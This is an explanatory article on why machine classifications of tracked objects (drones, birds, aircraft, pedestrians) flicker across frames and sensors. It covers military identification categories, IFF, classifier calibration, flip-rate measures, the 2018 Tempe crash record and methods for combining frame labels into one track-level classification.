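# Showing how machine classifications of a tracked object change over time and across sensors

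## Tracks, class labels and identifications

Tracking software follows an aircraft, ship, vehicle or drone by combining reports from radars, cameras and other sensors into one record. Along with position and speed, the record usually holds a label for the type of object, such as drone, bird or airliner. The label comes from a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of categories. The label can change many times while the object stays the same, and two sensors can yield different labels for it at the same moment. Designers of air-defense, coastal-surveillance and counter-drone systems have to decide how much of this change and disagreement to show the operator.

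Much of the public literature comes from military air defense, where a crew that is wrong about what it is tracking can fire on an airliner or on its own side. The vocabulary is inconsistent, and some authors use "classification" for what others call "identification". The terms are easiest to keep apart when taken in the order a crew meets them.

### From detection to symbol

A detection is one sensor's report that something is present at one moment. A rotating radar produces a new detection each time its beam sweeps past an aircraft, but an ordinary echo contains nothing that links it to the previous one. Software has to determine whether the two came from the same object, a step engineers call association. A track is a series of detections that software has attributed to one object. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), an edition of the US standard for symbols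 on maps and screens, defines a track in nearly the same way, with "contacts" in place of "detections".

The software gives each track a number, which crews then use to refer to the object. An object tracked by several sensors can have several numbers. *Data Fusion Processing for the Multi-Spectral Sensor Surveillance System (M4S)*, by Barker, Mori and colleagues, describes a 1998 design for a surveillance aircraft in which each type of sensor had its own tracker. Each tracker sent numbered fragments of track to a central program, which combined those it judged to come from the same object into one multi-sensor track. Combining reports from several sensors into one estimate is called fusion. The paper acknowledges research suggesting that one program working on all the raw reports would often do better, but the design used separate trackers for practical reasons, including computing power.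 If association goes wrong in a sensor's tracker or in the central program, a track number can end up following a different object, which is called a track swap.

The class label comes next, and is a classifier's answer to what kind of thing the object is. The identification follows, and is the judgment of whose the object is and how to treat it. In *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, Peri (2001) explains that classifying a target means deciding whether it is, for example, a MiG, a cruise missile or an Airbus, while identifying it means deciding whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. Software can help with identification too. The project Peri describes was to use operator-entered rules, geography and the position of air routes.

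On a warship, the result appears in the combat information center, the compartment from which the crew runs its sensors and weapons. In a ground-based missile battery, it appears in a control van, and the identification may have come from outside the battery. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) that batteries of the Army's Patriot missile could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile. They depended on higher headquarters, and in a large battle the traffic could saturate the data links and delay the identification.

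The operator sees all this as a small symbol. The shape of its border, the frame, shows the object's identification and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. The frame's color usually shows the identification too. The icon inside the frame shows what the object is. Optional text around the frame, known in the standard as amplifiers, adds details such as speed or altitude.

### What each sensor measures

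Electro-optical cameras, which use visible or infrared light, record shape. A person can check their pictures directly, which is harder with a radar echo. But cameras generally have a shorter range than radar, and the shape they record depends on the angle of view. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a trade journal's observation that a Soviet Su-27 fighter resembles the US Navy's F-14 when seen head-on and the US Air Force's F-16 from some other angles. In the planning figures of Barker and colleagues for an aircraft at 5,000 feet, the infrared camera had a range of 10 nautical miles and the moving-target radar had a range of 75. An object closing from the edge of radar coverage would therefore cover most of the distance before coming within the camera's range. Those figures describe a notional set of sensors, and present equipment will differ.

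Radar measures direction, distance (from the time an echo takes to return) and speed. The strength of the echo gives only a rough idea of size, because it also depends on the object's shape, orientation and electrical properties. A pulse lasting a microsecond is about 300 meters long, several times the length of an airliner, so a conventional radar shows an aircraft as a blob. Radars with much shorter pulses can pick out separate reflecting surfaces, which software compares with a catalog of known aircraft. The catalog has to cover every angle of view, since a side-on echo looks very different from a head-on one.

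Moving parts give radar another clue to what an object is. A wave that bounces off something moving toward or away from the radar returns at a slightly different frequency, which is called the Doppler shift. Spinning propellers, and the fan or compressor blades inside a jet engine's intake, add a pattern of small shifts to the one caused by the aircraft's own motion. A drone's rotors and a bird's wings also produce patterns. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that a jet's pattern depends on its engine, which limits what the method can distinguish. Fighters generally have small, fast fans and transports have large, slow ones, so the method should at least separate the two. It will not necessarily separate civil transports from military ones, because the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can use the same engine. It also works only when the radar has a suitable view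 of the engine.

Signals sensors, which the military calls electronic support measures, detect the object's own radio and radar transmissions. Peri describes how a transmission becomes a class label. The receiver measures the frequency, the width of the pulses and the interval between them, and compares these with a library of known transmitters. This produces a list of candidate transmitters with relative probabilities. A second database lists the types of aircraft or ship that carry each transmitter. Several types may carry the same one, so even a certain match can leave the class undetermined. The method also works only when the object transmits, which a careful opponent may avoid doing.

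IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The Mark XII system, long the US standard, sends the query at 1.03 gigahertz and receives the reply at 1.09. The querying antenna points the same way as the radar antenna, so the direction of the reply shows which radar track it belongs to. Civil air traffic control grew out of the same equipment. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) describes controllers' displays that superimpose the transponder's data on the radar track, adding identity and altitude to location and heading. Airliners also send ordinary coded replies, so such a reply does not prove that an aircraft is a military friend. An encrypted exchange, Mode 4 in older equipment and Mode 5 in newer, is supposed to provide that proof.

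A missing reply is much weaker evidence than a valid one. *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that question-and-answer systems can identify only friends whose equipment is compatible and working. Damage or jamming can silence a friendly transponder, and pilots can switch it off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this in the Vietnam War when they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a query would give them away. Neutral aircraft may have no military transponder at all.

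How much weight to give a failure to answer also depends on the proportion of friendly and hostile aircraft in the area. In an invented example, 190 of 200 aircraft are friendly, one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, and none of the ten hostile aircraft answers. Then 19 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft fail to answer, so an aircraft that doesn't answer is friendly about two times in three. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly argued that in wars where the United States has overwhelming superiority in the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so failure to answer would probably not justify firing.

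### Class, identification and intent

A crew can misidentify an aircraft that the classifier has labelled correctly. For example, a friendly fighter may be returning home with a broken transponder. The radar picks up the Doppler pattern of a fighter's engine, and the classifier labels the aircraft "fighter". The crew sends an IFF query, gets no reply, and identifies the aircraft as hostile. A better classifier would not have prevented this mistake, and might have made it more likely if a firm "fighter" label left the crew surer that it faced an attack.

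*Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes a series of questions about a blob in a thermal sight: whether it is a rock or a vehicle, wheeled or tracked, a tank or a personnel carrier, foreign-built or American, and allied or enemy. It calls the whole series classification. The last question is of a different kind, though, because even knowing the object's exact type may not answer it. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, opposing sides flew the same type of aircraft. Where the object came from and what it is doing often decide the answer.

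No sensor measures intent, such as whether a hostile aircraft is attacking, scouting or flying home. Crews infer it from course, speed, altitude and the general situation. The standard's definition of "hostile" partly covers intent, because it refers to behavior that indicates a threat, but the designation "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage."

The military symbology standard has seven basic identification categories. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) is the current US edition, and NATO (2023) publishes the allied counterpart. The definitions below come from the 2014 US edition, which took most of them from a NATO agreement. The Department of the Army's *Military Symbols*, a manual based on the 2022 edition, still applies that agreement.

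| Category | Meaning | Frame color (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through the identification process | Yellow |
| Unknown | A crew has evaluated the track but not identified it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behavior or origin suggest a friend | Cyan |
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
| Neutral | Evidence indicates that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
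| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality | Red |
| Hostile | Characteristics, behavior or origin indicate a threat | Red |

"Pending" means that nobody has evaluated the track, and "unknown" means that somebody has evaluated it but could not decide on an identity. The two are easy to confuse, and they share a color. "Suspect" and "hostile" also share a color, so a crew that attends mainly to color could miss the difference between a track that may be hostile and one that has been identified as hostile.

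A crew can mistake a friend or neutral for an enemy, or an enemy for a friend. Rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire, set in advance how the crew should treat an ambiguous object. Some require the crew to treat it as friendly until proven hostile, and others as hostile until proven friendly. Two crews under different rules can therefore reach different identifications from identical sensor data, even if neither has misread it.

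### Confidence scores and calibration

Most classifiers give each possible label a score. For one camera image, the scores might be drone 0.80, bird 0.15 and aircraft 0.05. The system assigns the label with the highest score and often displays that score beside it as a measure of confidence. Whether an operator can read the score as the probability that the label is correct depends on how well the classifier is calibrated.

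A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the labels with a score of 0.8, about 80 percent should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

P(label correct | score = s) = s, for every s.

Testing a classifier's calibration requires many past outputs with known true answers, because one correct or incorrect label shows almost nothing about it. Engineers group the outputs by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its labels that were correct. If 200 labels scored about 0.9 but only 140 were correct, the classifier was right 70 percent of the time instead of the 90 percent its scores implied, so it is overconfident in that range.

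Calibration also differs from accuracy. At a site where 95 percent of flying objects are birds, a program that labels every object "bird" with a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a drone.

A calibrated score can stop being calibrated when the equipment moves. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on data that are half drones and half birds, and a crew then uses it where only one object in twenty is a drone. In the original data, a score of 0.9 for "drone" meant odds of 9 to 1 in favor. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new odds are the strength of the evidence (here 9) multiplied by the odds before any evidence, which at the new site are 1 to 19. The same score now means odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 0.32, so the label is more likely wrong than right. This assumes that drones look the same at both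 sites and that birds do too. If they don't, the error could be larger or smaller.

The relative probabilities from a signals sensor need similar care because they rank only the candidates in the library. If the true transmitter is missing from the library, a wrong candidate will still rank first, possibly with a high probability.

### Present value, history and provenance

A display can show a classification's present value, its history and its provenance. The present value is the current label or identification, perhaps with a score. The history is the time-ordered record of earlier labels and scores and the reasons they changed. The provenance is the record of which source supplied each piece of evidence, when, and what working condition the source was in. The ordinary symbol shows only the present value. Its frame shows one identification and its icon shows one class, and each new value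 replaces the old one.

The Office of Technology Assessment describes a case in which the missing parts would matter. A radar aircraft tracks a fighter from its takeoff at an enemy airfield, and few people would dispute that the fighter is an enemy. The radar then loses the fighter behind a mountain. When an echo appears on the far side, the radar cannot establish that this aircraft came from the enemy airfield. If the crew carries the hostile identification over to the new echo, the screen shows the same red frame as before, although the identification now rests partly on a guess.

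## Why a tracked object's label keeps changing

A classifier that processes each camera frame separately can give one animal several labels within seconds. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows a rabbit that the classifier labelled a swan or a cat in some frames, and a deer whose label changed among horse, roe deer, fallow deer and red deer. These rapid changes of label while the object itself stays the same are called flicker.

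### Flicker, real change and track swaps

A real change in the object, or a track swap that moves the track number to another object, can leave the same list of labels in the record as flicker. The crew needs to know which happened. Flicker is a reason to trust the label less, while a real change may call for action. After a track swap, what the crew already knew about the track may describe a different object.

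Flicker is easy to recognize when the label changes several times a second, because few real objects change that fast. Slow flicker is harder to recognize because each label lasts long enough to look settled. For example, a classifier might label a hawk circling over an airfield "bird" when it is side-on to the camera and "drone" when it is head-on, with each label lasting several seconds. If comparing the labels with the hawk's heading shows that "drone" returns every time the hawk faces the camera, the angle of view probably explains the change.

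A label can change because the object's class has really changed, as when a person pushing a bicycle gets on and rides away. "Pedestrian" and "cyclist" are both correct, at different times, but a classifier may also alternate between them while the person is still walking. A rise from walking pace to cycling pace just as the label changes suggests a real change, as does a new label that lasts. An object's behavior can also change without its class changing. When a bird stops flapping and glides, its radar echo loses the pattern of its wingbeats, and the label may switch to "drone". The record of earlier flapping is good evidence that the new label is wrong.

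A track swap can look like the classifier correcting an early mistake as the sensor's view improves. For example, if a drone flies through a flock of gulls and the track continues on one of the gulls, the label changes from "drone" to "bird" and stays there. The new label is correct for the gull, but the crew has lost the drone. Signs of a swap include a jump in speed, heading or size when the paths crossed, or a neighboring track whose label changed from "bird" to "drone" at about the same time. Saved images from before and after the crossing could also help.

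*MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* (2025), which introduces a collection of bird videos filmed from drones, notes that flocking birds hide one another, making it hard to match detections of the same bird between frames. The matching method also greatly affects how often a tracker switches identities. *Stable Multi-Drone GNSS Tracking System for Marine Robots* (2025) describes trials in which turbulence shook the cameras badly. Software that matched detections by their overlap from frame to frame made 1.33 identity switches per drone per 500 meters, while a matcher that combined several cues made none in the same trials.

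Replaying the video won't always settle the question. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that answer questions about videos could follow an object as it passed behind something, disappeared or came back. People answered 89.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best of 23 models, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.5, answered 47.1 percent correctly. But on the questions about disappearance and reappearance, people scored only 75.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.4 percent, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. The models were given a limited number of frames from each video, and dedicated tracking software may do better.

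### What makes a label flicker

In a typical camera system, one program finds the objects in a frame and cuts out the part of the image around each. A classifier then labels each cut-out. Unless designers add a step that combines frames, the classifier doesn't use earlier labels, so anything that changes the cut-out can change the label.

A distant object covers few pixels, which gives the classifier little detail to use. If a camera spreads 4,000 pixels across a 40-degree view, each pixel covers about 17 centimeters at a range of one kilometer. A drone half a meter wide is then about three pixels across. At 250 meters it is 11 or 12 pixels across, which may be enough to show its arms. When the drone is only three pixels across, a slight change of light on one pixel affects a third of its width in the image.

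A tracked object's label can change when the object turns or the camera moves, because the angle of view changes. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines, and reports that paragliders can resemble bird silhouettes under certain viewing conditions. Its classifier misclassified 1.1 percent of non-birds as birds and failed to recognize 0.7 percent of birds. At ten frames a second, a classifier with even a 1.1 percent error rate would label a paraglider "bird" six or seven times a minute on average.

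Blur and occlusion (when something hides part of the object) remove detail for a few frames at a time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) studies a system that reads traffic signs from a moving car. Besides blur and occlusion, it lists oncoming headlights, distortion from the way the camera scans each frame, and small shifts in where the detector places its box around the sign. A shifted box gives the classifier a slightly different picture even if nothing on the road has changed. The paper also describes a slower flicker, in which a partly hidden sign's label alternates between two similar classes over several seconds.

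These disturbances matter most when two classes have nearly equal scores. If a classifier scores a frame 0.51 for drone and 0.49 for bird, a change of 0.02 in each score can reverse the label. A display that shows only the label makes this look like a major change, although the evidence has hardly changed. A drop in the top score from 0.95 to 0.80 would be much larger but would not change the label.

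How often this happens depends on how alike the classes look to the classifier. *AVID* (2026), which introduces a set of color and infrared images of tiny aerial targets, sets out a way to measure the likeness. Software first turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The method then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of birds and another to those of drones, and calculates a distance D between the two, which is zero if they coincide. If birds and drones are equally common, and the fitted distributions are right, the best possible classifier using those features has an error rate of at most

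½ × e^(−D).

The limit is 50 percent at D = 0, the same as guessing, and about 7 percent at D = 2. The calculation assumes the software has already located the target, so these figures are not error rates for a whole working system.

The label on the screen can change even when the leading class does not, because many systems show a label only when its score passes a threshold. If "drone" stays the leading class but its score varies between 0.58 and 0.62, a threshold of 0.60 makes the label alternate between "drone" and "unknown".

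Detectors have thresholds too, and a score that falls below the threshold can interrupt the track. *Albireo* (2026), which describes video object detection software for small computers, calls it "detector flicker" when a visible object falls below the confidence threshold in the next frame. If the tracker requires several detections before it shows a new track, the object can vanish from the output for several frames. If the tracker has also deleted the old track, the object returns with a new number and no history. *Following the Flow* (2026), on detecting small moving objects, found that rival methods often produced short segments that ended when the evidence weakened.

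Labels can also differ in how specific they are. A track labeled "aircraft", then "fighter", then "aircraft" again isn't contradictory, because a fighter is an aircraft and only the level of detail has changed. Three of the four labels on the deer in the wildlife paper were kinds of deer, so a system that only had to identify deer would have recorded the switches to "horse" as errors and ignored the rest. Designers can store labels as a tree, with "fighter" on a branch under "aircraft", and count only moves between branches. They would still need to keep a record of moves along a branch, because a change from "fighter" to "aircraft" may mean that the evidence has weakened.

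### Measuring flicker

The simplest measure is the number of label changes per minute on one track, but it depends on how often the system updates. A radar that updates a track every ten seconds cannot produce more than six changes a minute, however poor its classifier is.

Mishra and colleagues instead use the flip rate, which is the share of consecutive frames between which the label changes:

flip rate = label changes ÷ pairs of consecutive frames.

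They calculate it for each track of at least five frames and average the results. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (Park, Pal and Mok, 2026) proposes almost the same measure for apples on a conveyor belt, dividing by track length, but gives only expected results.

A label that rarely changes can still be wrong. Suppose a two-class classifier mislabels a proportion p of frames, and errors in different frames are independent. Two consecutive labels differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.07, the flip rate is about 13 percent, or 78 changes a minute at ten frames a second. The rate is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 1, because every frame then gets the same wrong label. In practice, errors tend to come in runs because neighboring frames have nearly the same angle, lighting and blur.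 The same number of errors then produces fewer changes, and each wrong label lasts longer.

The measure also has to leave out real changes. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) tests programs that label every pixel in a video. Its score considers only the places where the true label stayed the same over a set number of frames, and counts how many of them also kept the same predicted label. This requires recorded true labels, which a crew watching a live screen does not have.

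Track swaps should be counted separately. The usual measure is the number of identity switches, which counts how often an object's track number differs from the one it had in the previous frame. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) points out that this count ignores how long a switch lasts and penalizes a switch back to the correct number. The count also doesn't distinguish between an object that took over another object's number and one that received a new number after a gap. *Tracking of Intermittent and Moving Speakers* (2025), which follows people by their voices, helps to separate these cases by using one count for swapped tracks and another for swapped and broken tracks combined.

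### How much labels flicker

In the wildlife paper, Muthivhi and colleagues show that flicker happens but don't report how often. They imitated motion-triggered cameras by taking bursts of four frames, one second apart, from three collections of animal videos. The classifier alone was right 45, 77 and 22 percent of the time on the three collections, and combining frames along each track improved all three figures. They acknowledge that accuracy does not measure flicker directly and recommend adding flip rate in future work.

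In the traffic-sign study, Mishra and colleagues annotated 50,732 frames from four videos of Indian roads and tested several versions of their system. The full version had a flip rate of 0.69 percent. Without hysteresis, a rule that requires more evidence to change a label than to keep it, the rate was 2.23 percent. At 30 frames a second, those rates would mean about 12 and 40 label changes a minute. The version without hysteresis still took a vote among recent labels, so the classifier's raw output may have changed more often. Another version locked onto a label based on confidence alone. Its flip rate was 1.24 percent, lower than that of the version without hysteresis, but it was right less often, 62.6 percent of the time against 65.2.

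The study also suggests why tests on still images reveal little about these problems. Three earlier sign-reading systems scored between 90 and 95 percent on a standard detection measure on still images, but 20 to 30 percentage points lower on video. The stills came from the same recordings as the video, but the people who selected them had discarded frames with severe glare or blur, while the video test included every frame.

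Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, measured how often labels changed in drone video when programs labeled every pixel. In one sequence of 20 sampled frames, between 16 and 29 percent of pixels changed label from one frame to the next, depending on the program. Some changes were unavoidable because the drone was moving, so the same pixel showed different ground. Across five scenes, correcting for this motion lowered one program's rate from 30.25 to 26.24 percent, so most of the change remained. The scenes mainly show fixed features such as roads and buildings, so these rates may not apply to tracked objects.

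A track with two labels may look steadier than one with two hundred simply because its label has had less time to change. Jamwal's results have a similar limitation. When he combined all the labels for each small block of space, an average of about 96 percent of the evidence in a block supported its leading label. But the average block had been in view only about one and a half times, and a block seen once cannot have conflicting labels.

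The most capable general AI models are inconsistent too, though much less so. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them with images. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers, their average fell to 85.8 percent. The weakest model fell from 68.7 to 18.6 percent.

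Averaged across the models, about half of that loss came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, which is closer to flicker. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16 percent of the failures. The comparison with a tracker is loose because these models compose answers partly by chance and can answer the same question differently on two tries, whereas an ordinary image classifier normally gives identical images identical scores. The close variants are a better parallel to successive video frames. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

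### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the system's record of the last seconds before impact.

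The system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
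| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
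| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary; partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and fully in its path |

This was flicker, since the woman was walking with her bicycle throughout. The label changed five times in 4.4 seconds, not counting the changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, but it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Without a record of the woman's movement, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It did not predict that she would cross into the SUV's lane until she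 was already entering it.

A steady label would not have been enough if it was wrong, because the software predicted that a "vehicle" would follow its lane, and the woman was crossing the lane. The NTSB found that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her observed speed.

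The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

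The Tempe crash is good evidence that software should keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, because the car's software discarded them. It is not evidence that showing operators old labels would help them. The operator's job was to watch the road, and the tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement. She had been looking down toward her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

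Uber later made that change to the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But it also contained other changes and labelled her correctly early on, so the test does not show how much keeping the history alone would have changed the outcome.

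## Combining many frames into one classification for the track

A track-level classification is one label, or one set of probabilities, that software computes from all the classifier outputs for a track. Computing it usually requires no change to the classifier and very little processing time. In the traffic-sign system, Mishra and colleagues measured 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame for this step, compared with about 22 milliseconds to classify one sign. People also judge better from a sequence. The ornithologists who labelled pictures for *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* preferred whole flight sequences because a bird can be hard to identify from one image.

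Suppose a classifier outputs "drone" for 70 percent of frames that show a drone and 30 percent of frames that show a bird, at a site where drones and birds are equally common. Over ten frames of one track, it outputs "drone" seven times and "bird" three times. "Drone" is the obvious label for the track, but it is harder to say how confident the crew should be in that label, and common methods give answers from 58 to 97 percent.

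### Votes and averages

A majority vote counts the frames for each class c and picks the class with the highest count:

N(c) = Σ [yₜ = c].

Here yₜ is the label in frame t, and the bracket equals 1 if that label is c and 0 if it isn't. Park and colleagues chose this rule in their work on apples. In the example, "drone" wins 7 to 3. The vote doesn't use the scores, so a frame that scored 0.51 counts as much as one that scored 0.99.

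A confidence-weighted vote adds up the winning scores sₜ instead of counting frames:

W(c) = Σ sₜ × [yₜ = c].

Averaging also uses the scores of the classes that lost. If pₜ(c) is the score for class c in frame t, the average over n frames is

A(c) = (1/n) × Σ pₜ(c).

These rules can disagree about the same track. Suppose the seven "drone" frames each scored 0.55 for drone and 0.45 for bird, while the three "bird" frames each scored 0.95 for bird and 0.05 for drone. The last row of the table shows the Bayesian method, which multiplies the scores together.

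| Rule | Drone | Bird | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7 | 3 | Drone |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 3.85 | 2.85 | Drone |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | Bird |
| Product, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 | Bird |

The right answer depends on why three frames scored so high. If they were the only sharp frames, the crew should probably trust them. If the object was head-on to the camera in those frames, and the classifier is overconfident about that view, the vote is safer.

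*Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (Murray, Bowland and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for combining image scores into one classification per track, using videos from motion-triggered cameras in Guinea-Bissau. A classifier scored each cropped picture of a chimpanzee for visible signs of leprosy. Of 256 test tracks, 17 showed an animal with visible signs. Averaging and majority voting both found 15 of the 17 with no false alarms. Taking the highest score found all 17 but also flagged 39 other tracks, because one wrongly scored frame was enough to flag a track.

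The two simple rules also did better than neural networks trained to combine the frames and models that processed the video directly. The rules' balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of track, was 0.941, while the best of these models initially reached 0.853. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the disease being visible in a still picture. Birds and drones also differ in how they move, so a model that uses motion might do better on them.

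Plain averaging has a weakness at the ends of a track, where the animal is often only partly in view. One video model gave two segments from the middle of a track scores above 0.99, but it gave three segments near the ends scores close to zero. The average was 0.431, so the system missed a sick animal that it had seen clearly. The remedy is to average only the k best-scoring segments:

B(c) = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest values of pₜ(c)).

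If k is a quarter of the segments, rounded up, a track of five segments keeps its best two, and this track would score above 0.99. For the best video model, trimming leftover frames from both ends of each track raised balanced accuracy from 0.853 to 0.912, and averaging the best quarter of the segments then raised it to 0.964. With both changes, the model found 16 of the 17 tracks of sick animals, with three false alarms. Simple averaging of single pictures had found 15, with no false alarms. With only 17 such tracks, I'm wary of ranking the two methods.

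The choice of a quarter also flatters the result somewhat, because the researchers picked the fraction that gave each model its highest balanced accuracy.

Averaging the best segments works well when searching for one thing, such as disease, because a single good view can be enough to detect it. It is less suited to choosing between two classes. In the ten-frame example with uneven scores, the best three frames for "bird" average 0.95 and the best three for "drone" average 0.55, so the track would be labeled "bird" because of three misleading frames.

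### Multiplying the evidence

Recursive Bayesian updating keeps a probability for each class and revises it with every frame. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of how robots build labelled maps, describes it as a foundational technique for combining labels from repeated views. The rule is

new P(c) = old P(c) × P(yₜ | c) ÷ Z,

where P(yₜ | c) is the probability of getting that label from an object of class c, and Z rescales the results to add up to 1.

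With two classes, the calculation is easier to follow in odds. A "drone" label is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely from a drone as from a bird, so it multiplies the odds for drone by 7/3. A "bird" label multiplies them by 3/7. The three "bird" labels cancel three of the seven "drone" labels, leaving four. If the odds start even, they end at (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent.

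Many systems multiply the classifier's scores directly, as in the table above. This works if the classes were equally common in the training data. If they weren't, each score may already include the base rate, and multiplying ten scores counts it ten times.

Muthivhi and colleagues compared a majority vote with the product of the scores on their bursts of four wildlife frames. These are the percentages of correct labels with one of their simplest trackers, which matches animals by the center of the box around them:

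| Video collection | Single frames | Majority vote | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack | 45.2 | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| MammAlps | 77.2 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| SA-FARI | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.5 |

The product did best on all three, though on SA-FARI the vote did slightly better on a second measure that weights species by how common they are. The gains are modest. Combining frames can correct an occasional error, but if the classifier is wrong about an animal in most frames, combining them strengthens the wrong answer. Muthivhi and colleagues warn that this can reinforce a classifier's biases, particularly for rare species.

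The method is most useful when the network misclassifies the latest frame. *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* (2023) shows a lynx walking past a camera. The network labelled the last image "wolf", which is what a screen showing only the latest output would have displayed, but the combined result was still "lynx".

### Why neighboring frames share their errors

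The 97 percent figure assumes that the frames are independent, meaning that for an object of a given class, an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Video frames rarely meet this condition. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) studied robots that look for doors and signs. They point out that when a robot stands still in front of an unchanging scene, successive images are nearly identical, and they expected images beyond the first handful to add no new information. Neighboring frames share the classifier as well as the view, so if the classifier mistakes a hawk seen head-on for a drone, it will probably repeat the error until the hawk turns.

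Multiplying the probabilities from similar frames counts the same evidence repeatedly. Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, give the example of a classifier that scores one class 0.51 from each of 50 nearby viewpoints. The combined score is 88 percent, although each view barely favored that class. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* reports that combining frame probabilities along a track raises the result above 99 percent within three to four seconds. At the system's four frames a second, that is 12 to 16 pictures of one bird, many of them from similar angles.

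One correction is to estimate how many independent frames the track is worth. If every pair of frames has the same correlation ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

n* = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten frames and a correlation of one third, n* is 2.5. Each frame then gets a quarter of its normal weight, and the four surplus "drone" labels count as one. The odds fall from 30 to 1 to 7 to 3, or 70 percent. That is the confidence a single "drone" label would have given.

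Watching the object for longer has a limited benefit because, as n grows, n* approaches 1/ρ, which is 3 in this case. If 70 percent of the labels continue to be "drone", the probability that the object is a drone never rises above about 73 percent. Real correlations usually weaken as the object turns or the light changes, so later frames can add more than this formula implies. Engineers have to measure the correlation on tracks of objects whose class is already known.

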